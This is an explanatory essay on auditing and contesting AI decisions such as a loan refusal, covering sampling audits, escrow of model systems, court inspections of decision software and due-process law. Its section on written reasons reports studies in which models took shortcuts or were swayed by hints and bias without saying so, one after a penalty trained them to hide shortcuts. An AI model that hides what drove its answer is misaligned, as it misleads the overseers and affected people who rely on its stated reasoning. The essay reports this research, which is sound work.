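Suppose a lender uses a language model to summarise applicants' files, and the provider claims that 3% of the summaries contain an error. The auditor is willing to accept the claim if the true rate is within one percentage point of it, and wants to reject it if the true rate is more than six points away, which here means above 9%. The difference between these tolerances, g, is 0.05. If the auditor allows a probability δ of drawing an unrepresentative sample, the number of summaries to evaluate is

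m = 8 ln(2/δ) / g²

With δ = 0.025, m is 14,023. The simplest version of the method then works as follows:

1. The auditor picks 14,023 files at random and sends them to the provider.
2. The provider's staff check every summary, and the provider returns all 14,023 verdicts.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the verdicts put the error rate above 6.5%.
4. Otherwise, the auditor picks 294 of the summaries at random, checks them itself, and rejects the claim if it finds a false verdict.

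If the true error rate is above 9%, the rate in the sample is very likely to be above 7.75%. To report 6.5% or less, the provider would have to falsify at least 1.25% of its verdicts. The chance that all 294 checks miss the falsified verdicts is at most (1 − 0.0125)²⁹⁴, or 2.5%. Adding the 2.5% risk of an unrepresentative sample brings the chance that a false claim passes to at most 5%. By a similar calculation, an auditor working alone would have to check about 2,950 summaries, ten times as many.

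This calculation assumes that the auditor and the provider would always reach the same verdict on a summary. Real people disagree about borderline cases, and a single disagreement could make an honest provider fail. Couteau and colleagues therefore offer a second method. If the two sides disagree about a share κ of the summaries, the numbers of evaluations are

provider: 32 ln(12/δ) / (g − 2κ)²

auditor: 24g ln(12/δ) / (g − 2κ)²

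| Method, with g at 5 points and at most a 5% risk of error | Provider checks | Auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor works alone | 0 | 2,952 |
| Simple method | 14,023 | 294 |
| Second method, no disagreement | 70,153 | 2,631 |
| Second method, disagreement on 1% of summaries | 194,868 | 7,308 |

At this tolerance, the second method saves the auditor very little work, and with even slight disagreement it adds more work than it saves. It becomes useful when the auditor needs a much more precise answer. With g at one point and no disagreement, the auditor would check about 13,200 summaries instead of 73,800. These are worst-case guarantees, so an actual audit might need fewer checks.

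The auditor also has to collect the files. Couteau and colleagues proved that, when the cases come from a real population, the provider's help generally cannot reduce the order of magnitude of the sample the auditor needs. Invented cases are easier to obtain. After the provider has fixed its model, a public program could generate applicants from the result of a new public lottery draw. The provider would evaluate all of them once, and any number of regulators or consumer associations could each check a few.

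The certificate would then apply only to invented applicants. If the probability of any event differs by at most τ = 0.02 between the invented and real populations, the certified overall error rate could be off by up to two percentage points. For a group that makes up a share β of the invented applicants, the paper's bound on this discrepancy is 2τ/(β − τ). If β is 10%, the bound is 50 points, so the certificate could provide almost no information about a minority of that size.

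### Errors that enclaves and proofs can reveal

Attestations and proofs of correct inference make version errors much easier to detect. One made for Nadia's decision would identify the model version that scored her, and anyone could compare it with the approved version. The lender has to create this evidence when it makes the decision, because an enclave can attest only to runs that take place inside it.

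Signed records can also prove inconsistency if two bundles have the same input but different scores. If someone suspects an input error, the records establish which facts the model received, but not whether those facts were true.

An audit can reveal an unlawful factor or an invalid prediction only if somebody designs a suitable test. For example, if the test cases include nobody who moved in the past year, a lender could honestly prove equal approval rates even though its address rule keeps refusing people from a group that moves often. Couteau and colleagues cite research showing that companies can also manipulate verified evaluations by choosing which data, measures and settings to use.

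Enclaves could allow better tests by keeping people's data private. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that hospitals' AI models could now be tested on patient records in a protected environment that exposes neither the records nor the models' code. A lender could use a similar environment to let an auditor check whether its scores predict borrowers' repayments.

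A certified test would probably miss a hidden rule, just as an ordinary test would, and neither enclaves nor proofs can reveal a wrong standard. A timestamp might reveal a procedural error by showing that a refusal letter went out two seconds after the model's answer, too soon for anyone to have read the file, but a longer delay would not prove that someone had read it.

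## Third-party escrow and inspection under court order

Without a record signed at the time, an expert can examine Nadia's refusal years later only if somebody has kept the system that made the decision. The lender and its provider both have a stake in the outcome, so under escrow a neutral third party keeps the system. There seems to be no public record of a court opening an escrowed AI model for an affected person. The best evidence of what an inspection can find comes from lawsuits in which owners had to hand over simpler programs.

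### What a deposit must hold

Companies have used software escrow for decades to protect themselves in case a vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining a program they depend on. The vendor deposits the source code with an escrow agent, and a contract lists the events that entitle the customer to a copy.

Escrow for disputed decisions would need different terms. Nadia is not the provider's customer, so the contract or the law would have to give some right over the deposit to her or to a court acting on her complaint. She would need only an expert's report on the system, not a copy of it.

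Suppose her lender has replaced its formula with a language model that an outside provider runs. The weights alone would not reproduce her refusal.

| Item | Who has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | How the model responds to her file |
| Inference code (the software that runs the model) and a description of the hardware | Provider | Whether a change in the software altered the answers |
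| Settings, such as the temperature | Provider and lender | How much answers vary between runs |
| System prompt (the lender's standing instructions) | Lender | A rule against recent movers, perhaps in plain English |
| Retrieved documents, as they stood that day | Lender | An outdated policy, or somebody else's credit file |
| Logs of the input, the answer and every later step | Lender | What the model received, and what the lender did with its answer |
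| Fingerprints of all of these | Escrow agent | Whether anyone has altered the material since |

Neither company has everything on this list. The lender never sees the weights, and the provider may delete the lender's requests after a few weeks. Both would have to deposit their material in escrow, and each logged decision would have to include the fingerprint of the exact model version that produced it.

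### From deposit to inspection

The companies should make a new deposit before each new version goes into use. The agent should then build the system from the deposited files on a clean machine and rerun some logged decisions to find any missing parts, which are much easier to replace at that point than five years later. Even a complete deposit can be hard to run. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, had the full source code of a DNA program but still had to configure a database, install a custom Windows service, bypass the login controls and write scripts before they could test it on many samples.

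A deposit for disputes should open when a court or regulator orders it, as well as on bankruptcy. The evidence needed for an order could depend on what the applicant wants. Nadia's complaint alone seems enough for an order against deleting the deposit. An order to rerun her file might require some sign of a mistake, such as a false entry, and an order to search the whole system might require signs of a wider problem.

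The inspector should have no stake in a competing product, record every run (including those that help the other side), and leave without a copy of the weights. The order should also let the inspector report serious faults that nobody asked about.

The deposit has to last as long as disputes do. US credit rules generally require lenders to keep application records for 25 months, but applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, once the postponed duties apply. It would be safer to keep everything until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and longer if somebody complains. Since logs contain personal data, the lender could keep them itself and deposit only their cryptographic fingerprints.

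### Why Anthropic's preserved models are not in escrow

Several commercial escrow agents now advertise deposits of AI models, mainly for customers who fear losing a service. Deposits that a person affected by an AI decision could use have only been proposed.

The closest thing to these arrangements at a frontier company is Anthropic's November 2025 promise, in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare.

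Anthropic's promise to keep its model weights helps claimants, because a court can't order an inspection of weights that no longer exist. But Anthropic holds the weights itself, no outsider verifies that they still run, and nobody else has a right to have them examined. The promise also ends if the company closes, which is when an ordinary escrow agent would release its copy. And it doesn't cover a bank's instructions, retrieved documents and logs, which are also needed to reconstruct a refusal.

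Lenders that use open-weight models, which anyone can download, have an easier option. They can deposit the whole system themselves without asking the provider.

### New York's DNA program

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples containing several people's DNA. FST calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 supports the conclusion that the suspect contributed. The office used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For more than five years it refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a protective order, which limits who may see material and how they may use it.

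In July 2016 federal judge Valerie Caproni gave the defence in *U.S. v. Johnson* access under such an order, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. The experts found a function that the office had never disclosed. FST compares DNA at 15 locations, and the function left out any location where the frequencies of the variants found added up to at least 97% in any of four reference populations. It did this whether the missing data would have helped the prosecution or the defence. The office had added the function within about two months of first using FST, and had not told the state commission that approved the program.

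An official said in 2017 that the change had not affected FST's method. Matthews and colleagues, who include one of the defence experts and two members of New York's Legal Aid Society, tested this claim by running FST with the function on and off. They used 439 DNA mixtures from the office's validation study, and the function dropped data from 104 of them. They then compared 40 of those 104 mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. The function turned four correct exclusions into false matches and five false matches into correct exclusions. The verbal rating of the evidence, such as "moderate support", changed in about 0.4% of comparisons. According to their table, the rating moved away from guilt 73 times and towards it 43 times.

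This effect is much smaller than FST's reputation suggests, and the researchers found no sign that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants. But when the evidence was close to inconclusive, the rating often changed, and defendants in those cases had no way to know that FST had dropped data.

In October 2017 the judge lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request, and the news organisation published the code (*Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*). The city has never released the version of FST that the commission approved, so Matthews and colleagues had to imitate it by switching the function off. If each version had been deposited, they could have compared the two directly, and the fingerprints alone would have shown in 2011 that the program had changed.

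### Idaho's disability budgets

When Idaho cut disabled people's Medicaid budgets, one man's fell from $52,000 to $34,000. The state refused to explain its formula, but a federal court ordered it to disclose the system within weeks of the lawsuit. *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023), given to a US Senate committee by the plaintiffs' lawyer, describes the system as a set of formulas in an Excel spreadsheet.

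The spreadsheet showed how each answer in an assessment changed a budget. The worst fault was in the data behind it, which the plaintiffs traced through state records, sworn testimony from officials and their own three experts. The state started with 3,512 records but could use only 733, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). One rejected record showed a budget of $24 million. The remaining records included far too few from one region for its size. Eppink recalls that each official he questioned said somebody else could explain the cuts, until the referrals led back to someone he had already questioned.

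The results had already suggested a problem. The state estimated that up to 15% of budgets might be too low, and before it abolished an earlier form of human review, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. But only the inspection showed why the tool was unreliable. In March 2016 the judge ruled that the tool arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and so violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs on improving the tool and to test it regularly.

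The case also involved a private company's secrets, because assessors scored people's abilities in its copyrighted booklet. Participants could look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing. The publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and allow coaching. The judge found that the risk of error outweighed these concerns, since assessors copied scores by hand and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. A protective order limited to the relevant pages would remove most of the harm to the publisher.

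Vendors can also respond by leaving. When Idaho chose a new assessment, its publisher tried to stop participants from reading the manual, which it sold online for $130. Eppink testified that the publisher withdrew from Idaho rather than risk having to let participants see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge ruled in 2023 that keeping the manual from participants throughout the process "defies logic".

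### Arkansas's home-care formula

In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with a formula for deciding how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people needed. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyer who led the challenge. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) reported that the formula took up about 20 printed pages and sorted about 60 symptoms and conditions into categories, each worth a number of hours.

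Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas discovered during their lawsuit that the system mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) reports that they found this only after carefully examining the code and its technical documents. The Markup (2020) reported that the mistake cut the hours of hundreds of people.

The Markup blames the vendor that implemented the formula, while the AI Now Institute calls the missing conditions a design flaw and also mentions several coding errors. A patient who finds a coding error can ask the state to apply its own rule correctly, but one who finds a design flaw has to argue that the rule should change.

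The plaintiffs' lawyer said the state corrected errors under pressure from the press, but those errors were not the legal reason the formula ended. In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. The legislature later told the state to abandon the system.

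Comparing the hours of care for patients with and without cerebral palsy might have revealed the fault without inspection, but no single patient had those figures. Experts at the AI Now Institute's workshop thought that the agencies in such cases could have prevented some of the harm by testing their systems' outputs at the start.

### When a court must grant access

Corey Pickett faced a murder charge after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Analysts could not interpret the DNA on a revolver found along his escape route with traditional methods, so prosecutors turned to TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that linked him to the gun. His lawyers asked for its source code, which runs to about 170,000 lines. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that one person would need eight and a half years to read it all.

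Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code while supervised and filmed. The expert could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million for any breach. The defence's expert, Nathan Adams, who had also reviewed FST, objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in other fields.

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State v. Pickett* (2021) held that Pickett was entitled to the code under a reasonable protective order. He could also have the records of testing, bugs and changes. The ruling covers hearings on whether novel DNA software of this kind is reliable enough to use at trial, and the defendant must first show a "particularized need". Judges should consider:

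- whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert;
- how specific it is;
- how the court could protect the company's secrets;
- any other relevant facts of the case.

Under this test, Pickett could have faced the problem that Cen and colleagues describe, where claimants need access to show why they need access. He avoided it because the court accepted general evidence about how such software fails, so he did not have to identify a bug in TrueAllele.

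The terms of access can matter as much as the right to access. Defence teams in two TrueAllele cases at first got only a read-only iPad, a pen and paper. They later won an electronic copy that they could run and test, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

### Trade secrets and validation studies

*Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, a 2018 paper by the law professor Rebecca Wexler, argues that courts should not recognise a special privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases. Such a privilege can let a company withhold relevant evidence from a person who may go to prison. Judges can already reject irrelevant requests and restrict how the defence uses the material. Trade secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from taking valuable information, and a defendant is rarely a competitor. The New Jersey judges reasoned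 similarly.

Vendors can reply that protective orders do not always last. FST's code went from a sealed review to publication in about 15 months. But a public agency developed FST, and a private company would have a stronger argument for keeping its code sealed.

Vendors mainly argue that nobody needs the code because scientists can mix DNA from known people, run the program and count its mistakes. In March 2026 a federal appeals court accepted this argument in *United States v. Anderson*, a case about a gun found in Hunter Anderson's home. The court's opinion, written by Bove (2026), upheld the use of TrueAllele. Perlin reports in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* that the court refused to allow a "fishing expedition" through the source code, and that the defence had access to the program and to test data but ran no tests of its own.

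Perlin also ran five publicly available programs on the same DNA data, and all five linked Anderson to the gun. This is good evidence that the match did not come from a bug in TrueAllele. It is weaker evidence for TrueAllele's likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion, because the other programs' ratios ranged from about 1,700 to 17 trillion.

A validation study may not cover the version of the software used in a case. The office added the undisclosed function to FST after the state had approved the program based on its validation study, so the study described an earlier version. In Pickett's case, the campaign group Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. Matthews and colleagues add that developers tend to design studies that show their software working instead of looking for ways to break it. Perlin had co-written seven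 of the eight peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele in Anderson's case, though the court gave this little weight because the reviewers were independent.

The history of code reviews is also in dispute. The New Jersey judges relied partly on errors that analysts had found in a rival program, STRmix, but STRmix (2021) replied that some of what the court had heard about its software was incorrect.

Vendors rightly argue that running a program on known samples usually reveals more than reading its code, which is a reason to give the defence a working copy, along with the change log that shows which version each study tested. The refusal in Anderson's case is easier to defend because he could have run tests. A defendant who receives only the vendor's published studies has a much stronger claim to the code.

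The vendors' argument would be weaker against Nadia, because a laboratory knows whose DNA it mixed, while her lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. However, her liberty is not at stake, and the constitutional rule that helped the Idaho plaintiffs binds governments, not private lenders.

### Inspecting a model that nobody can read

Experts could read Idaho's spreadsheet, the Arkansas formula and FST's code. Nobody can read a frontier model's weights in the same way, so an inspector would have to rely mostly on replay and experiment. Matthews and colleagues gave a good example of this when they ran the program with and without the hidden function to find out how much it mattered.

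An inspector of Nadia's refusal could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the deposited system and check that it reproduces a sample of the lender's logged decisions. If it doesn't, the deposit may be incomplete or another version may have decided.
2. Run her file repeatedly and count the refusals. How many runs are enough is a statistical question.
3. Correct her years at her address and run the file again.
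4. Restore the original file, then remove or replace one part of the system at a time, such as an instruction or a retrieved document.

Suppose the model refuses her in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 10 after the inspector removes an instruction to "treat short address histories as a warning sign". That instruction would account for most of her refusals, and a judge could read it and decide whether it was lawful. If no instruction or document affected the refusal rate, the cause would more likely be in the weights. The inspector could still show which of her facts changed the result, but might never explain why.

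Reading the code would still help with the ordinary software around the model. A program that shortens long files before the model sees them could cut out Nadia's previous two years at her address, much as FST's function dropped data. An inspector could find that in the code within hours. The inspector might also find a failure like Idaho's in the lender's documents, such as that the lender never checked whether the model's judgments predict repayment.

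An inspector's failure to understand a system can itself be evidence. When Houston teachers challenged a secret system that rated their performance, the vendor let their expert review it only under severe restrictions. The expert concluded that nobody could interpret the system. The AI Now Institute reports that this conclusion strengthened the teachers' claim that the school district had denied them a fair process.

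### Cost, theft and who pays

The Idaho plaintiffs spent more than $40,000 on experts, and their legal team worked over 2,000 hours to win the ruling and secure a settlement. Few people would spend that much to dispute one budget, but the experts cost only about $11 for each of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme. The court ordered the state to pay about $400,000 of the plaintiffs' legal fees, but only after four years of litigation and because they had won.

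Storing a frontier model would cost little. A trillion weights at two bytes each take two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. If running the model took 16 GPUs at $4 an hour each, 40 hours of tests would cost $2,560. The expert's time would probably cost far more.

Theft is a more serious objection. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights and recommends keeping copies in as few places as possible, whereas escrow adds another. The provider could reduce the risk by encrypting the deposit and splitting the key into three shares, one each for itself, the agent and the court, with any two needed to open it. A thief who broke into the agent's systems could not read the weights, and the provider could not block a court-ordered inspection. The weights would become vulnerable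 again when the inspector ran them, so the tests should take place in a secure enclave.

For most disputes, it would be enough for the provider to keep the encrypted weights in its own building while the agent held the fingerprint and a share of the key. This avoids a second copy, but the provider could still lose or delete the only one. A court would need the power to penalise this, for example by presuming that the missing system would have supported the applicant's case.

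The provider and the lender should pay for deposits, because they profit from the system and can spread the cost over every decision. Matthews and colleagues suggest that public agencies use their buying power to favour software that outsiders can test. An agency could likewise make escrow a condition of its contracts. Inspections are harder to fund. If applicants have to pay first, few will ask for one, but if the lender always pays, some people will demand inspections without good reason. As a compromise, the lender could pay for a basic replay of the decision whenever a complaint is plausible, and a regulator or a fund financed by lenders could pay for wider searches that might help many applicants.

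## What due process would require of frontier models

The Idaho plaintiffs won better treatment because the US Constitution bars governments from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law. For more than half a century, American courts have worked out what this requires of welfare offices, schools and sentencing judges. Those cases mostly involved human officials or fixed formulas. A frontier model may give different answers to the same file and write reasons that have little to do with its answer, so some of the old safeguards need to be adapted.

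### Hearings before a benefit stops

In the late 1960s New York City could end a family's welfare payments by sending a letter with its reasons and allowing seven days to request a review. A higher official then reread the file. The family could send that official a written statement but could not meet them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the majority ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before it stopped the money. The city had to provide:

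- notice of the detailed reasons, early enough for the family to answer them;
- a chance to present evidence in person and question opposing witnesses, with a lawyer if the family hired one;
- an impartial decider who had taken no part in the original decision;
- a decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, with a statement of the reasons and the evidence behind it.

The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but it had to take place before benefits ended, because a person who wrongly loses welfare may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits".

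Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote the Supreme Court opinion that limited this right. A state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that a worker named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and he wanted a hearing before his payments ended. Powell weighed three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
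3. what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administrative work.

Eldridge lost. His benefits did not depend on financial need, and officials could judge doctors' reports on paper. He could see the evidence, answer in writing and collect back payments if he later won. Powell also expected that most people would demand a hearing if their payments continued until then. Justice Brennan, who had written the opinion in *Goldberg*, dissented, noting that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

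The two sides had also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Reviewers reversed 58.6% of one group of appealed decisions, but only 3.3% of all decisions. As with UnitedHealth's denials, neither figure is an error rate, and Powell gave them limited weight because claimants could add new medical evidence on appeal. An error rate estimated from a random sample of decisions would matter in court because the second factor concerns the risk of error in ordinary cases, not rare ones.

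As a rough guide, a safeguard is worth its cost when

Δe × L > c

Δe is the reduction in the probability of a mistake, L is the loss a mistake causes, and c is the cost of the safeguard per case. Courts do not decide cases by this arithmetic, and no sum of money fully measures what happened to Eldridge's family.

### Governments and companies

A county that stops somebody's benefits must respect due process even if a company built the model, but Nadia's private lender does not have to. The right also depends on having something to lose, and the Supreme Court has left open whether first-time applicants for a benefit have the same protection as people who already receive it.

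The legal scholar Danielle Citron adapted the doctrine to government agencies' software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She wanted the software to keep audit trails, and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer's answer. In 2021 Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for a broader right to contest AI decisions, including those that companies make.

Requiring companies in general to provide due process remains a proposal, though some statutes already grant parts of it. According to a summary from the Colorado General Assembly, the state's new law gives a company 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the system's role, whereas *Goldberg* required notice before the harm.

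In a July comment on Colorado's rules, the lenders' trade association AFSA (2026) warned of "unnecessary compliance burdens" on routine processes that federal law already covers. This is a fair objection to sending an applicant two notices with the same reasons, but a weaker one to a right to human reconsideration, which federal credit law does not generally provide.

### A prison sentence and a teaching job

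A Wisconsin judge refused Eric Loomis probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and risk assessments that suggested he was extremely likely to reoffend. Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS risk score because the maker of COMPAS kept its weights secret. The state Supreme Court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as how often police had arrested him, and argue that other facts made the score inaccurate.

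The court allowed the score only under conditions. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. They must also receive a written warning that the weights are secret, that the score describes groups instead of individuals, that some studies raise concerns about race, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records, but declining a case is not an endorsement of the ruling.

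These warnings give a judge reason to be careful, but they don't help anyone find out whether a particular score is wrong. Loomis could have spotted a false arrest count but not an unjustified weight. Because the method was secret, the two sides even disputed how the score used sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of sex without settling which account was true.

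Teachers in Houston did better. From 2011 to 2015, their school district rated them partly on a score that the software company SAS calculated from their students' test results. Teachers received a general description of the method but not the program or the statewide data. Their expert had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check the scores itself, and it would not promptly correct a mistake because a new analysis would cost money and might change every other teacher's score.

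In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers. The government had dismissed them over drug tests, but their urine samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that due process entitled them to arrange their own test of the samples, because a new test was probably their only way to show that the laboratory was wrong. Smith applied the same reasoning to the teachers' scores.

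This ruling let the teachers go to trial but did not decide the case in their favor. Smith also rejected their claim that using the scores was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers could therefore demand a way to check that SAS had calculated the scores correctly, but they could not stop the district from using a poor measure of good teaching. The Idaho judge went further and treated a tool's unreliability as itself a due process violation.

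SAS did not have to reveal anything. Smith wrote that the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed in a later settlement not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them.

The two cases differ mainly in how much the courts thought the score had mattered. Houston's lawyers, like Wisconsin's, said it was only one factor. Smith did not believe them, because the district had set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. His approach seems the better guide for AI, although his opinion does not bind other courts. Almost any deployer can say a person makes the final decision, so a court should look at how decisions are made in practice.

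### What changes with a frontier model

COMPAS and the Houston score were secret but fixed, so the same data should have produced the same number each time, and an expert with the program could have checked it. Frontier models are harder to check, partly because they change often. If the provider retires the version that made a decision, the affected person is in much the same position as the air traffic controllers without their samples. Keeping the old weights, as Anthropic has promised to do, helps only if somebody will run them for that person.

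A frontier model may also work as an agent that takes many steps before anyone sees a result. If each step were right 99% of the time and mistakes were independent, all 20 steps of a 20-step task would be right only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A benefits agency, for example, might use an agent to check whether a man still qualifies. The agent searches his file, emails a former employer at an old address, gets no reply, notes "employment unverified" and recommends ending his payments. Rerunning the last step would produce the same recommendation, because it would rely on the same note. The man would need a record of every step to discover that the email went to the wrong address.

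Responsibility is also harder to assign. The provider trained the model, a contractor may have connected it to the agency's files, and the agency wrote the instructions. Houston's school district refused to release the scoring program, partly by saying it did not have a copy. An agency chooses its suppliers, so it should answer to the affected person for the whole system and use its contracts to get what it needs from those suppliers.

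Even the right to question witnesses needs adapting. When someone asks a model why it refused a claim, the reply is new text, not a record of how it made the decision. Changing the facts of the claim and running the model again tests the decision much better than asking for an explanation.

### Written reasons that leave out the cause

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit shortcuts the model took, so an agency that copies it into its letter may give an incomplete explanation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave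 shortcuts out of its reasoning as well as, or instead of, avoiding them.

The shortcuts didn't involve benefits or loans, but a well-meaning provider could cause the same problem in those decisions. If it penalised every mention of ethnicity in a model's reasoning, the model might stop mentioning ethnicity but still be influenced by it.

A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Also in 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested language models on hiring decisions, giving them CVs and realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female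 candidates. The models could infer race from clues such as the applicant's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. These figures are a reason to test the model in use, but they don't estimate how often it omits an influence, since newer models may do better or worse.

The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping, because a reviewer has a strong reason to investigate if it cites an applicant's ethnicity, though the lack of any mention proves little. Some providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so an agency's contract should require the provider to store the original.

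The mismatch also matters less when the law sets a clear test. If a benefit ends at an income of $2,000 a month and payslips show $2,300, excess income is a sound reason to end the benefit, whatever led the model to it. The mismatch matters more when the model has judged that a claim looks suspicious, because nobody can check that judgment against a payslip.

### Thirteen refusals in twenty runs

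Suppose Nadia's lender now uses a language model, and an inspector restores the version that refused her. The inspector runs her original file 20 times with the same settings. The model refuses her 13 times and approves her 7 times.

The observed refusal rate, r, is 13/20, or 65%. If the runs are independent, the usual range for the true rate is the 95% Wilson interval. With n for the number of runs and z = 1.96, it is

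[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For Nadia this gives a range from about 43% to 82%. More runs would narrow it.

| Runs | Refusals | 95% interval for the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 43% to 82% |
| 100 | 65 | 55% to 74% |
| 400 | 260 | 60% to 70% |
| 20 | 20 | 84% to 100% |

A reviewer can conclude that the system is inconsistent about Nadia, which a single approval would have proved. The reviewer cannot yet tell whether the system refuses her more often than it approves her, since the interval includes 50%. The 65% refusal rate is also not the probability that she deserved a refusal, because a model that refused her in all 20 runs could be wrong every time if her file still contained the false address history.

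The best response is to set the model's answer aside and have a person decide the case afresh. Giving Nadia another run would reward persistence, since an applicant with a 35% chance of approval per run has an 88% chance of at least one approval in five. Taking the majority of several runs would make the results more consistent, but a lender that reported only the majority would make a close case look clear. At a true refusal rate of 65%, a majority of three runs would refuse her 72% of the time, and a majority of 21 runs would refuse her 92% of the time.

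Lenders could instead set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word. This also hides how close the decision was, and the answers may still vary. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that the computer grouped requests differently depending on how busy it was. After they rewrote the software so that the grouping no longer affected the answers, all 1,000 were the same. An inspector should also reword the file or reorder its facts, because a decision that depends on the order of two payslips is arbitrary even if each version always gets the same answer.

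A reviewer who wants to catch close cases needs to run the model enough times. If the model would approve someone 10% of the time, 20 runs have a 12% chance of showing no approvals. With 50 runs, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

Repeated runs can also test the reason given in the refusal letter. Suppose the stated reason is Nadia's credit card debt. If the inspector removes the debt and the model still refuses her in 12 of 20 runs, the debt probably made little difference. If refusals fall to 3 of 20, the debt almost certainly mattered, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 0.3% of the time.

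### A minimum set of duties

The three *Mathews* factors can help decide which safeguards to require, and when. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 people's benefits each year, 500 of them wrongly. For $12 per case, it could replay the decision 20 times and have a caseworker review the file for 15 minutes before each cut-off. If this prevents 100 of the 500 mistakes, Δe is 0.01. If each mistake costs a claimant $2,400 in missed payments, Δe × L is $24 per case, twice the cost of the check, even without counting unpaid rent or missed meals.

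The result depends on how quickly the check happens. At $800 a month, each extra day of payments to the 9,500 people who no longer qualify would cost the agency about $25 per case, enough to change the result if only money counted. The check should therefore take place within the notice period.

A payment company might close a million accounts a year, nearly all of them opened by bots. Checking every closure in the same way would cost $12 million and help few people. If 20,000 owners objected, checking only their accounts would cost $240,000. *Mathews* does not bind the company, but the same factors suggest what a fair law could require of it.

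| Duty | Stopping a benefit | Closing a payment account |
|---|---|---|
| Save the inputs, every step and the exact version | Always; storage is cheap, and without a record a mistake may be impossible to prove | Always, though the company may keep some details from the owner |
| Replay the decision | Before every cut-off | When the owner objects |
| Give reasons specific to the case | Before the money stops, with the evidence | Soon after the closure; a reviewer can see details that would help a fraudster |
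| Provide a human who can reverse the result | Before the money stops, in person if the claimant wants | Within days if the closure blocks wages or business income |
| Have outsiders test the system | Before use and after each significant change | Regularly, on a random sample that includes closures nobody disputed |

A payment company has a good argument for freezing an account before hearing from its holder, because a thief could empty it during a week's notice. *Goldberg* cited cases in which officials seized unfit food and held the hearing afterwards. But losing access to an account can be as serious as losing benefits. A market trader who cannot reach her takings may be unable to pay her rent, though someone with a second account may hardly notice.

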